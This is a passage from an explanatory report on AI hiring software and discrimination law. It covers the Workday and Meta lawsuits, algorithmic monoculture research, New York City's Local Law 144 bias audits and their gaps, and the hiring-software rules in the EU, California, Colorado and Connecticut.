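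Workday's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most applications fail with or without AI, so a biased feature would mainly change who gets through, not how many do. People who joined the suit because employers kept rejecting them will also report rejections from everywhere. But the figures do weaken the inference from Mobley's long run of failures. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives totals that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness: 356 million applications in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Imagine an applicant with slightly worse odds, a 5% chance at each of 100 employers, 18 of which use the features. That is roughly their share in Workday's comparison. If the features make no difference, the chance of 100 rejections is

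0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%.

If the features reject this applicant every time, only the other 82 employers leave anything to chance, and the figure is

0.95⁸² = 1.5%.

A run of 100 rejections is unlikely under either explanation, so it does little to show which is right. Among millions of applicants, many will have such a run by bad luck alone.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs could test whether age or race affects the score by putting real résumés through each feature twice, changing only the graduation year or the college, as researchers have done with other résumé screeners. They would then need employers' records to show that a lower score made a recruiter less likely to open the file.

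No court has yet considered Workday's justification. Comparing skills with a job posting looks easy to defend, since recruiters already do it. Treating a gap in employment as a measure of ability is harder to defend, though an employer may say that recent experience matters. Workday might also have to justify using one tool for thousands of different jobs, but employers hold the records of how their hires performed. The age claim is easier to defend against, because federal law requires only a reasonable factor other than age, not business necessity.

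### Does the vendor or the employer decide?

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The employer writes the job posting, switches the features on and configures them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court could judge whether it acted as an agent only job by job. Workday makes good use of Lin's spreadsheet example here, since she agrees that a vendor is not liable for carrying out criteria the employer chose.

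The plaintiffs' best reply is that the employer does not choose how the software turns a résumé into the word "low". A recruiter with hundreds of applications may never open those labeled that way, in which case nobody at the company has considered the applicant. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin has also held that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. The University of Washington experiment supports her reasoning, because participants who had the final say still tended to follow biased recommendations.

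Both arguments are right about part of the process. Workday controls how an applicant scores, and the employer controls what happens to people with low scores. An employer that reads every application has kept the decision, while one that interviews only "strong" matches has left most of it to Workday. Workday is therefore probably right that its role differs between employers, but this is a better argument against a nationwide class than against Mobley's own claim. Even under the agent theory, employers cannot escape liability by delegating their hiring.

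### The layoffs at Meta

Mobley does not know whether an algorithm scored him. Employees may know more about their employer's software and still be unable to prove what it did. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its plan to lay off 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce. The employees allege that Meta chose whom to lay off using internal AI systems, records of keystrokes, counts of how much each person used AI tools, and performance rankings that an algorithm helped to produce (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). All 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received a disability adjustment.

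Someone who takes three months of parental leave in a six-month period will record about half as much activity as an equally productive colleague. If Meta ranks people by total activity, the person on leave falls towards the bottom. Dividing each person's total by the months they worked would put the two level. The employees allege that Meta made no such adjustment, and that the method burdens women more than men because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

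Meta said that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Judge William Orrick denied an emergency request to stop the layoffs, observing that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Reuters' *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026). His ruling does not settle whether Meta discriminated.

The employees may never get a public answer, because they had signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. They asked the court only to keep them in their jobs until the arbitration ended. Arbitration is confidential, so even if one employee proved that the ranking penalised leave, the next would have to prove it again.

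### Enforcement after 2025

The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. But on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed the order that gave disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the EEOC later dropped cases it had been pursuing for workers.

The order changed who enforces the ban on indirect discrimination, but the ban remains because Congress wrote it into Title VII and a president cannot repeal it. Ortutay and Olson note that workers can still sue if the EEOC rejects their complaints, and that several states have bans of their own. This makes Lin's ruling on California law more important, since it gives applicants across the country a possible claim that does not depend on federal policy. Some states and cities have also passed laws on audits and notices, of which New York City's is the best known.

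Private suits are a poor substitute for EEOC investigations in one respect, because plaintiffs may wait a long time for evidence and may be bound by arbitration agreements. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that workers' arbitration agreements do not bind the agency. It could have investigated Meta's rankings or Workday's scores without either obstacle. Mobley spent more than a year persuading a judge to let his case reach the stage at which Workday had to hand over evidence.

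### When every employer uses the same screener

Mobley complains partly that one company's software screened his applications to more than 100 employers. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared parts. It can harm people even if the software treats every protected group alike.

Suppose that ten employers each interview 20% of applicants. If they judge independently, and all applicants have the same chance, the probability that all ten reject a given person is

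0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%.

If all ten employers use the same screener with the same settings, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, and the probability of this is 80%. Out of 1,000 applicants, 800 get no interview instead of 107, and the other 200 get ten each. The average is two interviews per person in both cases, and no employer has become stricter. If only five employers share the screener, the probability of being rejected by all ten is 0.8 × 0.8⁵, or 26%.

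Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of this effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divide the share of people whom every decision maker fails by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the example with ten employers, this gives 0.8/0.107, or about 7.5. A value above 1 can be fair, since ten careful recruiters would also tend to reject the same unqualified person. In tests on standard datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data consistently failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task.

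Employers can also lose when they share an algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), modelled two firms that hire in turn from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that ranks people more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next person on the same list, even if the algorithm has overrated that person, whereas a separate recruiter would have judged the remaining candidates independently. They proved that in some cases each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together hire weaker candidates than if neither had adopted it.

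Monoculture also has advantages. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a large market and found that more applicants get their first choice when employers share an algorithm, because anyone who scores well gets many offers and can pick. People with time to send 200 applications also gain less of an edge over those who send ten, since every employer scores an applicant the same way. Neither advantage does much for applicants whom the algorithm underrates.

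Employers that buy screening software from different vendors may still misjudge the same applicants. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Employers who replace several weak screeners with the best LLMs could therefore make fewer mistakes, but make them about the same people.

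How far this applies to Workday depends on the facts in dispute. The plaintiffs say that its tools share a component that disadvantages the same people everywhere. Workday says that employers configure three separate features in their own ways, which would make their decisions less alike. Even if the plaintiffs are right, discrimination law helps only where the people shut out belong disproportionately to a protected group. An applicant whom the software marks "low" 100 times because of an odd job title has no claim under that law, and would also struggle to discover the pattern, because each employer sees only its own rejections. Workday hosts all the employers' records, but its contracts with them bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order.

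## New York City's bias audit law: can disclosure keep hiring software fair?

Derek Mobley had to sue Workday before it handed over any records. New York City tried to make figures about hiring software public without lawsuits. Its council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain kinds of hiring software unless an independent auditor has compared the software's results by sex and race and the employer has published a summary. No other government had required such audits before. The law sets no limit on how large a disparity may be, so its effect depends on people reading the summaries and acting on them.

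### What employers have to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. It covers early screening as well as the final choice. The job must be based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

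An auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, although either may commission the audit. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure the audit has been done.

Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and the qualities it will assess, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, overstates this as a right to "opt out".

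The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation. A large employer could easily afford the maximum for thirty days, which is $44,000 (500 + 29 × 1,500) plus any fines for missing notices.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the women's ratio is

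0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

An impact ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, may post the result and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

A ratio also leaves out sample size. It would still be 0.75 if the tool had selected 20 of 100 men and 12 of 80 women, a gap that chance could easily explain. The ratio can look reassuring when most people pass. If a tool lets through 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, yet women are four times as likely to be rejected.

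The auditor has to calculate ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women, which can reveal problems that are hidden in the broader groups. But these combined groups are often tiny. The detailed rules, in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), include an example with only 12 Asian women, whose ratio is 0.33.

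### Scores and pooled data

Many tools give a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates a scoring rate for each group, which is the share of its members who score above the sample's median. In the department's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82.

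Comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss disparities in who gets interviewed, because employers seldom interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25 that the audit would not show.

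An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, but an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data before relying on such an audit. Combining the data can hide a disparity at an individual employer, whereas in the Workday case it could create a disparity that none of the employers had.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
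|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 950 of 2,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

Employer A may post the pooled figure of 0.95, even if the employers used the tool for different types of jobs.

Pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. The summary could show each employer's own figures next to the total, but the law doesn't require this.

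### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a published audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

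Missing data make all of these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several they outnumbered those who had. The city doesn't let auditors fill the gaps by guessing from names, as researchers and LinkedIn do. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could change a group's selection rate. If the tool selected *s* of the group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the rate lies between

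s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the earlier example, the tool selected 120 of 800 women. If another 200 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 12% and their ratio 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate would be 32% and the ratio 1.6. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. Even so, the audits are much less informative than ratios reported to two decimal places suggest.

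Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and the city has set no standards for test data. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about the tool. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

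### Why so few employers published one

The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), in which 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to post, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Someone looking at a careers page can't tell whether a firm reads every résumé by hand, ignores the law, or has lawyers who concluded that the law doesn't apply. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

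The city's rules make it easy for an employer to conclude that the law doesn't cover its software. Software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgment. Suppose a firm gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and a recruiter's rating and a written test 35% each. The law doesn't cover the tool, because its score doesn't have the most weight.

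The software's score may still decide who gets the job. If the recruiter and the written test give nearly everyone 6 or 7 out of 10, while the software's scores range from 1 to 10, most of the difference between applicants comes from the software. If the software's score counts for 30% of the total, an applicant with a 9 from the software and two 6s gets 6.9 overall, while one with a 3 and two 7s gets 5.8. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice asked how strongly a lender draws on a score in practice. That is a better question than how much formal weight the score has, but it is harder for outsiders to answer.

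*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, from Columbia News Service, quotes a critic who said that employers avoid the law by claiming some human involvement, and that it "has no teeth". Human involvement exempts an employer only if the software is also not the most heavily weighted factor, but nobody outside the firm can check the weights. An employer that sees a bad ratio in a draft audit also has a strong reason to decide that its tool was never covered, because publishing the figure could help a rejected applicant sue. Published audits may therefore show better results than average.

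The law also excludes software that searches for people who haven't applied. It doesn't cover LinkedIn's recruiter search or Facebook's delivery of job advertisements, although both affect who applies.

### Complaints that went to the wrong office

The department mostly waited for complaints, and at one point told Columbia News Service it had received none. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, about its study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

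In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

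The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with data, methods and the auditors' independence. All 32 were on researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so the department had checked employers that were at least trying to comply and could learn nothing from this review about those that hadn't posted an audit.

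The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) The refusals matter more than the promises because handling complaints better does little when applicants have no reason to file one.

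This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff and is interested in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

### What the audit never asks

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" New York's law doesn't require auditors to check this. Random selection would do well in the audit, as it would on the four-fifths check that some vendors use, but a good test of a skill the job needs might have a poor ratio.

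Local Law 144 also doesn't require auditors to look at age or disability, so it would not have required the figures that the older applicants suing Workday need. Adding age would be simple where employers know it. Disability is harder, because many applicants don't disclose it and a tool may affect each condition differently. A timed game might put someone with a hand tremor at a disadvantage but not someone who is deaf. An average over all disabled applicants could hide this, so an auditor would have to examine what the game requires people to do.

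Selection rates also don't show whether the software caused a gap. Researchers test for this by changing only the name on a résumé. New York's auditors may add such a test, but an employer with enough real data can't use it in place of the ratios. The law would be more useful if it required both, with ratios calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. The agency could then at least compare a list of audits with a list of employers.

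### Four other approaches and a recruiter with a chatbot

If a recruiter pastes 50 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five, the answer counts as a recommendation under New York City's law. The law applies if the recruiter gives that answer more weight than any other factor. But the required audit is poorly suited to this use, because the employer would need a record of each answer and of the applicants' race and sex, and the recruiter may later reword the request or the developer may update the model. If the recruiter asks for a paragraph on each applicant instead of a ranking, it is doubtful whether the law applies.

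The EU's AI Act goes much further. It classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, and the provider must manage risks, check the data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, which comes closer to requiring that it work. Employers must tell applicants that they are using it. Systems that don't materially influence a decision are exempt unless they profile people, so the loophole in New York's law is mostly closed in the EU. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

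A chatbot's developer doesn't usually offer it as hiring software. Under the Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. The employer in this example could then have to document a model it didn't build and cannot inspect. This would probably encourage employers to choose specialised products whose vendors accept those duties.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, fit the chatbot better. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they apply even when a recruiter has the final say. They apply existing discrimination law, including the law on age and disability, and require employers to keep records for four years. They don't require an audit, but an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence in a lawsuit. This gives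 employers a reason to run a test that would convince a court, not just one that meets a formal requirement. The weakness is that somebody still has to sue. From January 2027, separate privacy rules add duties to notify people about automated decisions, but only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of obligations for California employers.

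Colorado moved towards disclosure. Its 2024 law would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to assess their systems' effects. The state postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law starts in January 2027 and drops the duty of care and the assessments. It gives people notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, and a chance to correct their data and ask for human review. These rights are more useful to a rejected applicant than a table of ratios on a website. When the system is a chatbot, though, the explanation is the weakest of these rights, as it is under the GDPR.

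Connecticut's SB 5, also from 2026, combines the two approaches. An employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool, and from October 2027 it must also notify applicants. The first rule works as well for a chatbot as for any other software because it doesn't depend on an audit of the model. Notice is harder to guarantee, because a recruiter can open a chatbot on a personal account and the employer can't tell applicants about a tool it doesn't know about.
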